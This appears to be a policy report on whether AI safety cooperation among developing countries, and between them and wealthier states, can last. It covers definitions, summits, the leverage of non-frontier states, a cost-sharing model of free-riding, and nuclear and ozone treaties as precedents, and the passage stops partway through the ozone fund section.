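# Cooperation on AI safety among developing countries and with wealthier states

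## Who the partners are and what they mean by AI safety

Governments cooperate on AI safety when they test AI systems together, share what they learn about the harm these systems can do, or agree on ways to limit it. Most of their countries use AI but build little of it. Companies in the United States and China produce most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026).

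Developing countries have begun to work on AI safety with one another and with richer states while the United States and China compete over AI. It is unclear whether this cooperation can last, and answering that question requires some agreement on which countries count as developing and what the partners mean by safety.

### The Global South and its forms of cooperation

"Global South" is a political label for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The "Global North" is the wealthier industrialised states. The labels don't strictly follow geography, since India is north of the equator but belongs to the South, and Australia is south of it but belongs to the North. According to Hogan and Patrick's *A Closer Look at the Global South* (2024), the American activist Carl Oglesby probably coined the term "Global South" in 1969, but the politics behind it are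 older. The Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from 1961 and still exists, brought together states that did not want to take a side in the Cold War. The Group of 77, or G77, has pressed the economic demands of developing countries at the United Nations since 1964.

The label covers countries with very different economies. Burundi's GDP per person, $259, is less than 4 percent of Colombia's. The Indian strategist C. Raja Mohan objects that the label treats many countries as one bloc and so denies each its own agency. Hogan and Patrick accept that the countries differ widely, but suggest reading the label as the name of a shared grievance against an unequal world economy rather than a list of members.

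The grievance does affect how governments vote. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2022 on a resolution for a "new international economic order", the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia, New Zealand and Europe opposed it. Türkiye abstained and, by Hogan and Patrick's account, the rest of the world voted in favour. But a testing laboratory costs a government far more than a vote does.

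Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that the South will form a bloc on AI any time soon. They sort countries by what each can do and what each wants. Most African Union members put development first. The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN seek a balance among outside rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want technology and rules of their own. The island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean work mainly through regional and UN bodies. Cai and Guan expect loose coordination on particular problems, such as the price of computing power or the shortage of data in local languages.

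In South–South cooperation, developing countries work together, relying mainly on their own resources and decisions. *About South-South and Triangular Cooperation*, published by the UN Office for South-South Cooperation (UNOSSC), adds the principles that the countries of the South set the agenda and that nobody attaches conditions to the help. South–North cooperation joins developing countries with wealthier states. In triangular cooperation, two or more developing countries run a project and a wealthier state or an international body funds or supports it. UNOSSC says this form exists because southern governments that want to help other developing countries often lack the money and expertise, and because northern donors get more out of their aid by pooling it with southern resources.

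Suppose Kenya and Tanzania write a test of how well chatbots give medical advice in Swahili. If they use their own staff and budgets, that is South–South cooperation. If Kenya writes it jointly with a British institute, it is South–North. If Japan pays and the two African governments run the project, it is triangular. The UN definition also requires triangular projects to be "Southern-driven", so a project in which Japan picked the models, chose the questions and decided what to publish would not qualify.

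### China, Singapore and India

These definitions all depend on which countries count as developing, and the official lists are broad. UNCTAD's *Country classification*, from the UN's trade and development body, counts all of Asia as developing except Israel, Japan and South Korea. So China, Singapore and India all appear among the developing economies in the United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026). The UN's statisticians also leave the classification partly to the countries themselves. UNCTAD notes that each state makes a sovereign decision about whether it belongs to a developed or a developing region.

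China is the hardest country to classify. It builds frontier models and has the world's second-largest economy, but calls itself a developing country. Its income per person gives that claim some support. The World Bank classifies countries each July by national income per person. In the 2026 update, China's figure was $14,230, just $145 below the high-income threshold, according to Human Progress, which cites Our World in Data.

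In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would stop seeking the special terms that developing countries can claim in World Trade Organization negotiations, according to Fortune (2025). But China kept its developing-country status. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, Hannes Lenk, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, explains that WTO agreements contain no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare themselves. He adds that China keeps the concessions it already has and can continue to side with developing members. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the country "always a member of the Global South" in remarks published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The Group of 77 lists China as a member, but the Chinese government supports the group without considering itself a member, and the group's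 2023 summit was called "G77 and China".

Singapore is a rich country, but in diplomacy it acts as a small state of the global South. In *NAM and G77*, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it an active member of the G77. It has chaired the Forum of Small States, now 108 countries, since founding it with Barbados and Cabo Verde in 1992. It also trains officials from other small island states, according to the ministry's *Small States*, and in 2024 it launched an AI guide for small states with Rwanda, allAfrica reported. When Singapore trains an official from Fiji, the UN lists class it as South–South cooperation, although the gap in wealth between the two governments looks much more like South–North.

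India counts as a developing country by income. UDLAP's *Mapped* (2026), a Mexican university's repost of a world income map, lists it as lower-middle-income. India also helped to organise the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states, from which the Non-Aligned Movement grew. But it is more powerful than many other developing countries. Hogan and Patrick describe India and China as intense rivals for leadership of the South, and mention analysts who speak of a "South of the global South", meaning the smaller and poorer countries that both can push around. India's interest in a shared AI project may therefore differ from Malawi's even where both governments use the same language about inclusion.

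So the UN category is a poor guide to who controls the money and decisions. A Chinese government programme for African regulators formally counts as South–South, and China's money would not make it triangular, because China is not on the list of developed countries. But the programme is an offer from a great power to states with far less leverage. It is more informative to ask who pays for each arrangement and who could stop it.

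### Two meanings of AI safety

In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) defines AI safety as the technical, institutional and regulatory work to make AI systems reliable and secure and to prevent harm to people, institutions and societies. Hardly any government would object to this definition, but governments disagree about which harms to look for.

Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, divides AI risks into two kinds in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). "Model risk" is danger that arises from what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing the code to exploit it. "Deployment risk" is harm that arises from how and where people use a system, such as when an automated welfare system wrongly cuts off a family and leaves them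 no way to appeal.

Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm where people use it. These evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological or chemical weapon, supporting a cyberattack, deceiving evaluators or acting on its own in unsafe ways. A clinic might use a model with none of these abilities to translate medical instructions into a language that its developers paid little attention to. Orembo cites a real failure of this kind, the machine translation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides", from the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of experts. In the clinic example, the evaluation was accurate but did not cover the language, so a mistranslation could still endanger the patient.

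The translation example does not fully support the argument. A wrong translation is a defect in the model, and testers who added the language to their tests would find it. In the welfare case, the software may do exactly what its designers intended, and much of the harm comes from the lack of any way to appeal, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Wider testing would therefore address some deployment risks, but others need courts, regulators and a press that can act on a complaint. Orembo makes this point too, arguing that a transparency report is a reasonable instrument where institutions can turn disclosure into consequences, but stops working where they cannot. Orembo argues from examples and does not count how often these harms occur, so the claim that they are more pressing for most Africans than frontier risks is plausible but remains a judgement.

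Frontier models can, however, harm countries that neither build nor use them. Someone with a capable model can attack a bank in Lusaka from anywhere, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread beyond the countries that train models. Orembo calls the frontier risks "legitimate concerns" and also starts from the premise that some countries' public institutions have fewer resources to prevent or remedy harm. In those countries, a power company will also find it harder to recover from a cyberattack. This argument is based on exposure rather than a count of attacks, but it is reason enough not to conclude from Orembo's essay that model risk is the rich countries' problem.

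The two risks call for different partners. People who speak the language and know the welfare office are best suited to study deployment risk, and developing countries have plenty of them. Testing for model risk requires access to the model. If anyone can download it, the main obstacles are expertise and computing power. Otherwise, testers need permission from its developer, which is probably an American or Chinese company.

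### Institutes and summits

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models, studies their risks, and shares its findings with companies and other governments. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Institutes differ in emphasis. Sengupta writes that Singapore's prioritizes safety tests in several languages, while India's, which the government announced in January 2025, promotes research on Indian datasets. Such work partly addresses deployment risk.

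Institutes often test models before public release, and Orembo notes that this access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. A company could presumably end it. Few developing countries take part in such work. Kenya does, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments interested in testing.

The institutes grew up alongside a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, in November 2023, 29 governments, counting the European Union as one, signed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and produced a promise by ten countries and the EU to link their institutes. In Paris, in February 2025, the emphasis moved towards economic opportunity; 61 countries signed the declaration, and the United Kingdom and the United States refused.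 New Delhi, in February 2026, was the first of the four in a developing country. Its declaration dealt mainly with access to AI and with development, and 88 countries signed it by the count in Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. (Sengupta gives 92, a figure that includes international organisations.)

### Four tests of durability

The number of signatures tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but that does not mean cooperation grew stronger. Research ICT Africa calls the New Delhi commitments minimal and "operationally thin", since the declaration is not binding, the programmes under it are voluntary, and the summit created no new coalition of states. Cooperation is durable if it continues after a funder leaves, a government changes or a great power objects. Four tests are a better guide to durability than a list of signatories.

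1. A written mandate. Some document should give a named body a definite task. A declaration of shared aims does not pass, however many governments sign it.
2. Funding that does not hang on one donor. If a single ministry, foundation or company could end the work by not renewing a grant, the work is only as durable as that donor's interest in it.
3. The staff and equipment to repeat the work. A country that took part in a joint test once, on a partner's computers and with a partner's engineers, passes if it could run the test again on next year's model without them.
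4. Survival of a political shock. The shock may be an election, a budget cut, a quarrel between members or pressure from Washington or Beijing.

Cai and Guan put most weight on the capacity measured by the staff-and-equipment test. They think it is easy to get developing countries to sign agreements, but that inclusion becomes real when those countries can evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get access to computing power. That seems right for model testing, where a partner that cannot run the tests has to trust someone else's results. It is less obviously right for diplomacy, where a small delegation with a good lawyer can sometimes achieve a lot.

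The original campaign for a new international economic order shows that an arrangement can be formally adopted and still fail in practice. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote in May 1974. It had twenty principles, a programme of action and the backing of most of the developing world, but the United States opposed it from the start. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, many of the governments that had asked for the new order needed money from the International Monetary Fund and adopted free-market policies partly to get it. Hogan and Patrick note that people still disagree about why the campaign collapsed. Some think the free-market programme was the better idea, while others think the North used its power to block reform. Either way, the declaration did not protect the coalition once its members needed their opponents' money.

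Survival is the most direct of the four kinds of evidence, but it takes the longest to get. Anyone can check a mandate, a budget or the number of engineers today. But the oldest AI safety institute dates from late 2023, and an arrangement that has never faced a shock has not passed the test, even if it looks healthy. Survival can also be partial. The British institute kept its state backing when it was renamed in 2025, but Sengupta reads the change as a move towards narrower security priorities and away from broader effects on society. On that reading, a partner government worried mainly about deployment risk lost the part of the work it had most reason to join for.

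## Why states without frontier models might matter, and when cooperation lasts

Even lasting cooperation on AI safety could achieve little if the countries involved cannot affect how companies build and use AI. Most research on governing dangerous AI has concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) was an early challenge to the assumption that other countries hardly matter. It focused on the danger that an AI system more capable than the best humans would cause a global catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never intended. It argued that India, Singapore, Brazil and some coalitions of developing countries could help determine whether that happens.

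The argument, including later writers' additions, is that a government without a frontier model can make dangerous AI more or less likely. Companies that build frontier models need data centre sites, data, labour, minerals and customers in other countries. Those countries' governments control access to these and can attach safety conditions to it. International rules also depend on countries voting for them and accepting them, so even countries with nothing to offer these companies have some influence.

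The main reason to doubt that states without frontier models matter is that a few companies and two governments make the important decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that a small number of private firms choose what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The American and Chinese governments could overrule them, but have reasons not to. According to *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), several official policies in both countries put innovation ahead of governance, and states generally have an incentive to remove barriers to anything that adds to national power.

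Chesterman also gives part of the reply by pointing out that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. The strength of this reply depends on which of these powers a country holds. Malawi's government, for example, can't give orders to an American company the way Washington can.

By 2026 the debate had widened beyond catastrophe. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) accept that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set the standards that everyone else has to follow. They argue that this is why the "Global Majority", their name for roughly the same countries as the Global South, should have a larger part in writing the rules. Otherwise these countries will depend on systems and standards from places unlike their own. This argument does not depend on showing, as Abungu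 and colleagues wanted to, that developing countries can help prevent a disaster.

### Data centres, data, labour and minerals

Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, and the host country's government can send inspectors. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's tens of thousands of data centres were big enough to house an AI supercomputer. Training, unlike answering users' questions, doesn't have to happen near the users, so in principle a company can do it wherever land and power are cheap. Brazil and India had 4 percent of all data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India. Abungu and colleagues want host governments to require companies to report large training runs, punish those that don't, and carry out random inspections.

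A company that dislikes these conditions can build somewhere else. Almost half the world's data centres are in the United States, according to Okolo and Raji, and Abungu and colleagues concede that American regulation would probably remain the main constraint on American companies. They also expect data centres to move south, partly because governments there are desperate for investment and will offer land and tax breaks. This weakens their case, since a government that has just cut a company's taxes to attract it is unlikely to subject it to surprise inspections. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it abroad, so the government gains leverage, but harsh treatment would discourage future investors. Host countries would have more leverage if they all set the same conditions, because a company could not then use one country's looser terms to bargain with another.

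Data gives governments a different kind of leverage. Abungu and colleagues suggest that a country with a lot of valuable data, such as India, could require companies to keep it in the country and so push them to train models there. But a company could instead train its model without that data. The model would then probably work worse in Indian languages, which would hurt Indian users, but its ability to help with a cyberattack would hardly change. So control of data looks more useful for reducing deployment risk than model risk.

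The premise about labour has held up less well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to prefer the kind they chose. Much of the related labelling work has gone to poorer countries. OpenAI hired Sama, a firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data for limiting harmful outputs. Sama reportedly paid its Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages and taxes, which would make training more expensive and very capable AI harder to build. But they admit that the leading companies may be rich enough to pay, and that other methods could replace human feedback. They don't discuss the risk that developers, who use this labelling to make models less harmful, might buy less of it if it were more expensive and keep building.

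Restricting mineral exports would be a poorly targeted way to put pressure on AI developers. A country with a large share of the world's copper or cobalt controls one of Chesterman's strategic inputs and could restrict exports. But data centres use only a small share of the supply of either metal, so an embargo would hurt carmakers and power companies far more than AI developers, and the exporting government would lose revenue immediately. A mining country could perhaps trade supply for investment or computing power, but seems unlikely to trade it for a rule about how a company in California tests its models.

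The premise about open models is stronger. Some developers release models that anyone can download and fine-tune (train further on new examples), either to improve them or to remove their safeguards. By 2023, new methods had made this possible with little hardware. The developer can't control what others do with a model after releasing it, so the government where the fine-tuning happens may be the only one able to act. Abungu and colleagues want such governments to require risk assessments and, in severe cases, approval before release. They concede that this takes well-resourced and efficient regulators, which most developing countries have lacked, but argue that India and Singapore run such bodies for goals that matter to them, such as tax collection.

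Abungu and colleagues begin by citing Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's claim that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". If so, even a small state matters, because a dangerous model or a company could escape through gaps in its rules. The claim fits the misuse of downloadable models and companies looking for lax rules. It is much less convincing for the decision to train the next frontier model in the United States, because gaps in Paraguay's laws, for example, don't make that easier.

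### Markets

A government can set terms for selling a model even if it can't stop a company from building it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examine how far twenty jurisdictions have done this. None hosts a frontier developer, but each has a substantial market, regional influence or active regulators. They include the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Existing duties fall mostly on businesses that deploy or buy AI systems.

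The analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, thinks these governments should stop trying to constrain frontier developers. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, enforcing it against frontier companies is politically fragile, and the US federal government treats control over AI development as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that these governments can realistically govern only how people deploy AI. The figures fit his view of what governments have managed so far, but they can't show what would happen if a large market imposed a duty on developers, because none outside Europe has tried.

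A rule in one market matters more if it changes what companies do everywhere. The EU's data-protection law did this because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether AI rules will spread the same way. One side says they won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork. The other side says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive.

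A rule's effect depends on what it requires. If Nigeria requires a risk assessment, a company can write one just for Nigeria. If Nigeria requires the model to refuse certain requests, the company may find it cheapest to change the model for everyone, or it may leave Nigeria. Unlike Europe, Kenya alone is probably not a rich enough market to keep a company from leaving. Companies would find it harder to leave if Africa or Southeast Asia had a common rule, but neither region has one. The African Union's AI strategy is non-binding, and the ASEAN guide contains only advice for governments and businesses.

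### Votes and legitimacy

Developing countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly, and Abungu and colleagues argue that these countries have shaped international rules before, citing, among other cases, the lighter duties that poorer countries won in the Paris climate agreement and the 2001 declaration that confirmed governments' right to override drug patents. In both cases, developing countries won more freedom for themselves. A rule to stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model would have to restrict a great power, and a General Assembly majority can recommend such a rule but not enforce it. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had neither the appetite nor the money for ambitious new institutions.

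Developing countries' votes give them influence over AI rules, but they may not use it in favour of caution. Abungu and colleagues worry that these countries will come to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth, and will then back weaker international rules and relax their own laws on data and labour. There is some basis for this worry in the climate talks, where India argued that poorer countries needed room to keep growing and depended on coal to do so. Abungu and colleagues suggest inviting developing countries into talks early and training their officials in the risks. This may help, though officials who understand the risks may still decide that their country needs the growth more.

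Legitimacy is harder to measure. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) defines it as broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority, and most AI agreements have little of it by that standard. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

Abungu and colleagues give two reasons why a company should care about those hundred countries even if none of them can build a frontier model. The first is that countries which have to fight for a voice will distrust whatever rules emerge. The second is that shutting them out would anger many citizens of rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities from the excluded countries. They offer no evidence for the second reason, and voters in rich countries have tolerated the exclusion of poor countries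 from many negotiations.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a more practical use for legitimacy. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A third country with enough technical skill and credibility could mediate between them or certify what each claims. The examples are South Korea, Singapore and India, which have gained influence by delaying choices, aligning with one side only on some matters, and hedging (keeping working relations with rival powers to avoid depending on either). The two governments would still decide, but a third could affect what they agree on. However, few countries have the skills for the role, and a certifier has little power over a government that can ignore its verdict.

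Okolo and Raji want developing countries to help create agreements from the start, and object to inviting them to the sidelines or asking them to sign a finished text. Even helping to negotiate an agreement may not be enough to get countries to sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but by July 2025 none of the five had signed. No African state took part in the negotiations, according to Schwab and colleagues, and Ghana and Cameroon became observers of the responsible committee only after the text was final.

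### Inclusion against speed

Even if developing countries matter, one could argue for leaving them out at first. Every extra government brings interests that the others have to accommodate, and AI companies release new models faster than diplomats finish treaties. Even supporters of universal membership see the difficulty. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by an international group with many Chinese members, calls for a system centred on the United Nations but lists differences in development, capacity and priorities among countries as obstacles to cooperation.

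Wider participation may also draw attention away from severe risks. A minister whose country has unreliable electricity has good reason to talk about computing power and skills, and time at a summit is limited. This seems to have happened at the AI summits, where the main subject moved from frontier safety to access and development as the number of signatories grew.

But rich countries began the shift away from safety before any developing country hosted a summit, and their reasons had little to do with how many delegations were present. Chesterman points out that by 2025 the American and British governments had both renamed their safety institutes, and that the Paris summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Many attendees thought the Paris summit was closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The New Delhi summit may have continued the shift.

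The most exclusive alternative is a partnership limited to those who build frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other institutions, a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out most of the largest training runs. The expected benefits are a clear lead over rivals, less pressure to cut corners and better protection against espionage. But according to the paper, it would also concentrate power further, from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one. The partnership would be fast, but it would leave out China, which would have strong reason to race harder, and other countries would have to trust the one remaining project.

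A milder approach is to choose participants partly by what they can contribute. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests considering technical capability, research infrastructure and experience in AI governance, along with geographical diversity. But the first three criteria favour countries that already take part. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning and language models, and only one African country belongs to the International Network. Infrastructure, standards and working relationships are hard to reverse once they are in place, so a country that joins later may have to accept them as they are. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* calls this "governance dependency".

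The number of countries in an agreement should depend on its purpose. A few experts can test whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, and including more delegations would add delay and spread dangerous knowledge. But a company can avoid a duty to report large training runs by moving to a country that never agreed to it, so a reporting agreement among a hundred states may achieve more than one among ten, even if it takes longer to reach.

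The lack of a crisis may delay agreement more than the number of participants does. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the United Nations required the Second World War. If this holds for AI, keeping Kenya out of a working group won't produce a treaty much sooner. Including Kenya could save time when the crisis comes, because its regulators would already be in contact with everyone else's.

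### When cooperation pays

Governments that agree on what to do may still stop cooperating. Chesterman notes that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas treats AI governance as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone gains if all contribute but each is tempted to leave the work to others. Developing countries have an extra reason to cooperate because many can't afford to work alone. Okolo and Raji observe that cooperation in Latin America lets countries pool money and expertise and avoid duplicating work, and that small countries gain most.

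To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose several countries want to know whether chatbots give safe medical advice in their languages. Writing the test, buying computers and training staff costs 10, no matter how many countries take part, and the members split this fixed cost equally. Each country then spends 1 adapting the test to its own language and gets results worth 3. With n members, each gains 3 − 1 − 10/n, or 2 − 10/n.

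| Members | Share of fixed cost | Net gain for each | Net gain if a donor pays half the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8 | −3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | 1 | +1 | +1.5 |

A country that tests alone loses 8, so it won't. In a group of ten, each member gains 1. Members break even if the group shrinks to five, and at four each loses 0.5 and the group should dissolve. Cooperation is more fragile than the gain of 1 suggests, because each departure raises the cost that each remaining member pays.

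The first threat to cooperation is free-riding, which can happen without outside interference. Suppose the members publish their test for anyone to use. A country that contributed nothing can take it, pay 1 to adapt it to its own language and gain 2, twice what a paying member gains. If every country waits for the others to pay, nobody writes the test. Members could prevent this by keeping the test private, but safety tests are more useful to the world when others can use and criticise them.

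Repeated dealings make free-riding less attractive. Suppose the group writes a new test each year and shuts out anyone who took the last one without paying. A free-rider gets 2 once and then nothing, while a loyal member gets 1 every year the programme runs. If there is always an even chance of another year, a loyal member can expect 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, the same as the free-rider. If the chance is any higher, loyalty is the better choice. A group therefore has a good chance of lasting if its members expect it to, but a rumour that the money is running out can be enough to end it.

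Outsiders can also pay members to leave. Suppose a sponsor, perhaps a great power that wants a country to use only its own testing programme, offers one member of the group of ten a side payment of 1.2 to quit. The member leaves because it would gain only 1 by staying. The remaining nine gain about 0.89 each, so the next departure costs the sponsor less. Buying out five members in turn takes just over 1, then 0.89, 0.75, 0.57 and 0.33, or about 3.5 in total. The last five then gain nothing from staying, and a programme that was worth 10 to its members is destroyed.

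The group could match the sponsor's offer to keep the first member from leaving. When that member leaves, the other nine lose 1 between them, and matching the offer would take only 0.2, or about 0.02 from each. But they would need to hear about the offer in time and have a fund to draw on. A great power's offer is much less dangerous to the group if it doesn't require the country to leave, because the country can then take the 1.2 and stay in, for a total of 2.2.

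Donors create the opposite problem, a group that exists only because of their money. If a donor pays half the fixed cost, four countries that would each have lost 0.5 gain 0.75 instead, and the programme looks viable. When the donor leaves, each country loses 0.5. They can avoid this by recruiting two more members before the grant ends, since each country in a group of six gains 0.33 without a donor. Or they can use the grant to make the work cheaper, for instance by training local staff or writing software that next year's test can reuse. Four countries can pay for the programme themselves once the fixed cost falls below 8.

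The example treats all countries as equally rich and equally interested, when in practice one large member might pay most of the cost and expect to choose the questions. It also ignores the cost of working together, which matters for the dispute about inclusion. If meetings and translation cost each member 0.1 for every country in the group, the gain for ten members falls from 1 to zero, and no other group size does better. The example also leaves out threats. Sponsors can threaten to cut off trade or chips as well as pay, and they may lose nothing by doing so if the country gives in.

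A country's gains and losses are not the same as its government's. A side payment may go to a ministry while the harm from having no test falls on patients who get bad advice. A sponsor could then succeed with much less than 1.2. The example also assumes that the members can test the models. If a developer withholds access, the results are worth nothing, and every member loses whatever it paid in.

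## What earlier technology agreements show about durability

The cost-sharing example shows how a group of countries could break up. No AI arrangement has run long enough to show how often that happens, but four older agreements on dangerous technology have. In 1967 Latin American governments signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up an agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Both agreements are among developing countries. The other two, a 1990 fund to protect the ozone layer and a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) framework for sharing flu viruses, also include wealthier states.

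### A regional ban on nuclear weapons

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several Latin American governments feared that nuclear weapons anywhere in the region would make it a target and start an arms race they couldn't afford. A commission began work in Mexico City in November 1964 on a treaty to make the region a nuclear-free zone. According to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, the governments disagreed about where the zone should end, whether nuclear weapons could pass through it and how to check peaceful nuclear plants. They signed the treaty on 14 February 1967 in Mexico City's Tlatelolco district.

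The members promised not to test, make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and kept the right to nuclear energy. In return, they wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all ratified a separate protocol containing that promise.

The members fund and run the treaty's agency, OPANAL. The amended *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (OPANAL, 2002) gives each member one vote, though richer members pay more because the scale of contributions takes account of the UN's criteria. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, each member makes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks its nuclear activities. OPANAL therefore avoids the cost of a large inspectorate.

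The treaty's main difficulty was that the two countries in the region most able to build a bomb stayed outside it for 27 years. By default, the treaty would take effect only once every state in the region had ratified it, the outside powers had ratified their protocols, and the members had concluded their agreements with the IAEA, so a single holdout could have blocked everyone. But Article 29 allowed any state to waive these conditions for itself, and the treaty's own agency could start work once the treaty was in force for eleven states. By January 1989 it was in force for 23.

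Argentina had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Brazil had ratified it but was not bound by it, because it had not used the waiver. Both wanted to keep the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, and both disliked the special inspections that other members could demand. Amendments later left those inspections to the IAEA alone, and the treaty took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil that May. Cuba ratified in 2002, the last of the region's 33 states to do so.

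The waiver probably saved the treaty by letting willing countries start without the unwilling ones. It also meant that for a generation the treaty bound mostly countries that had no prospect of building a bomb. An AI agreement could similarly include most of Africa and Latin America without limiting anyone who trains a frontier model.

### Two rivals that inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina distrusted each other in the 1970s and 1980s, when military governments in both countries ran secret nuclear programmes. Brazilian intelligence officers filed reports on "the Argentine bomb", and a Brazilian security document from 1984 listed nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes, among the aims of Brazil's own programme. Papers released since then contain no evidence that either country was building a weapon. But because of the suspicion, the United States blocked exports of fast computers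 to Brazil's state oil company, space institute and universities.

Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to move from general nuclear cooperation to inspections. They signed a cooperation agreement in 1980. Elected presidents replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and Brazil's president visited Argentina's uranium enrichment plant in 1987, according to the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created on 18 July 1991. Each country accepts inspections by the other and in return can check that its neighbour isn't building a bomb.

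Brazil and Argentina each name two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. They swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine. The inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in to inspect plants in the other country. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

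The two governments pay for ABACC, so no outside donor could close it by leaving. In its *Messages from the Secretaries*, the agency credits its reputation to steady political commitment, money and technical support from both countries, and its own independence. This is a self-assessment, but the IAEA provides an outside check. Under its *Agreement of 13 December 1991* (1994) with Brazil, Argentina and ABACC, the IAEA also applies safeguards in both countries, and the two agencies inspect plants jointly.

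ABACC carried out its thousandth inspection in 2000, its two-thousandth in 2009 and its three-thousandth in 2018. It averaged about 111 inspections a year in both periods, almost the same as in 2024. During those years Argentina defaulted on its debts, trade between Argentina and Brazil slumped more than once, and power passed between left-wing and right-wing governments. ABACC completed its whole inspection plan in 2020 despite the pandemic, and again in 2024, when Presidents Lula of Brazil and Milei of Argentina were openly hostile to each other.

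This is the best evidence among the four cases that cooperation between developing countries can survive political shocks. But the rivalry had largely ended before the inspections began, and trade between the two countries grew sevenfold in the five years after the agreement. Good relations may explain ABACC's survival better than its design does. No great power tried to break it up, and the US Department of Energy has cooperated with it since 1994, so its record doesn't show what happens when the US or China objects.

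ABACC's inspectors also had to confirm that enrichment plants were making no material for weapons without learning how the machines worked, since that knowledge could help someone build a bomb. Developing a way to do this took years of experiments with foreign laboratories. AI companies have a similar reason to keep outsiders away from their models, and ABACC's experience suggests that inspection is still possible under such secrecy, though slower and more expensive.

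### A fund with equal seats

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year got an extra ten years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because the extra time didn't give them money for new factories. Their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

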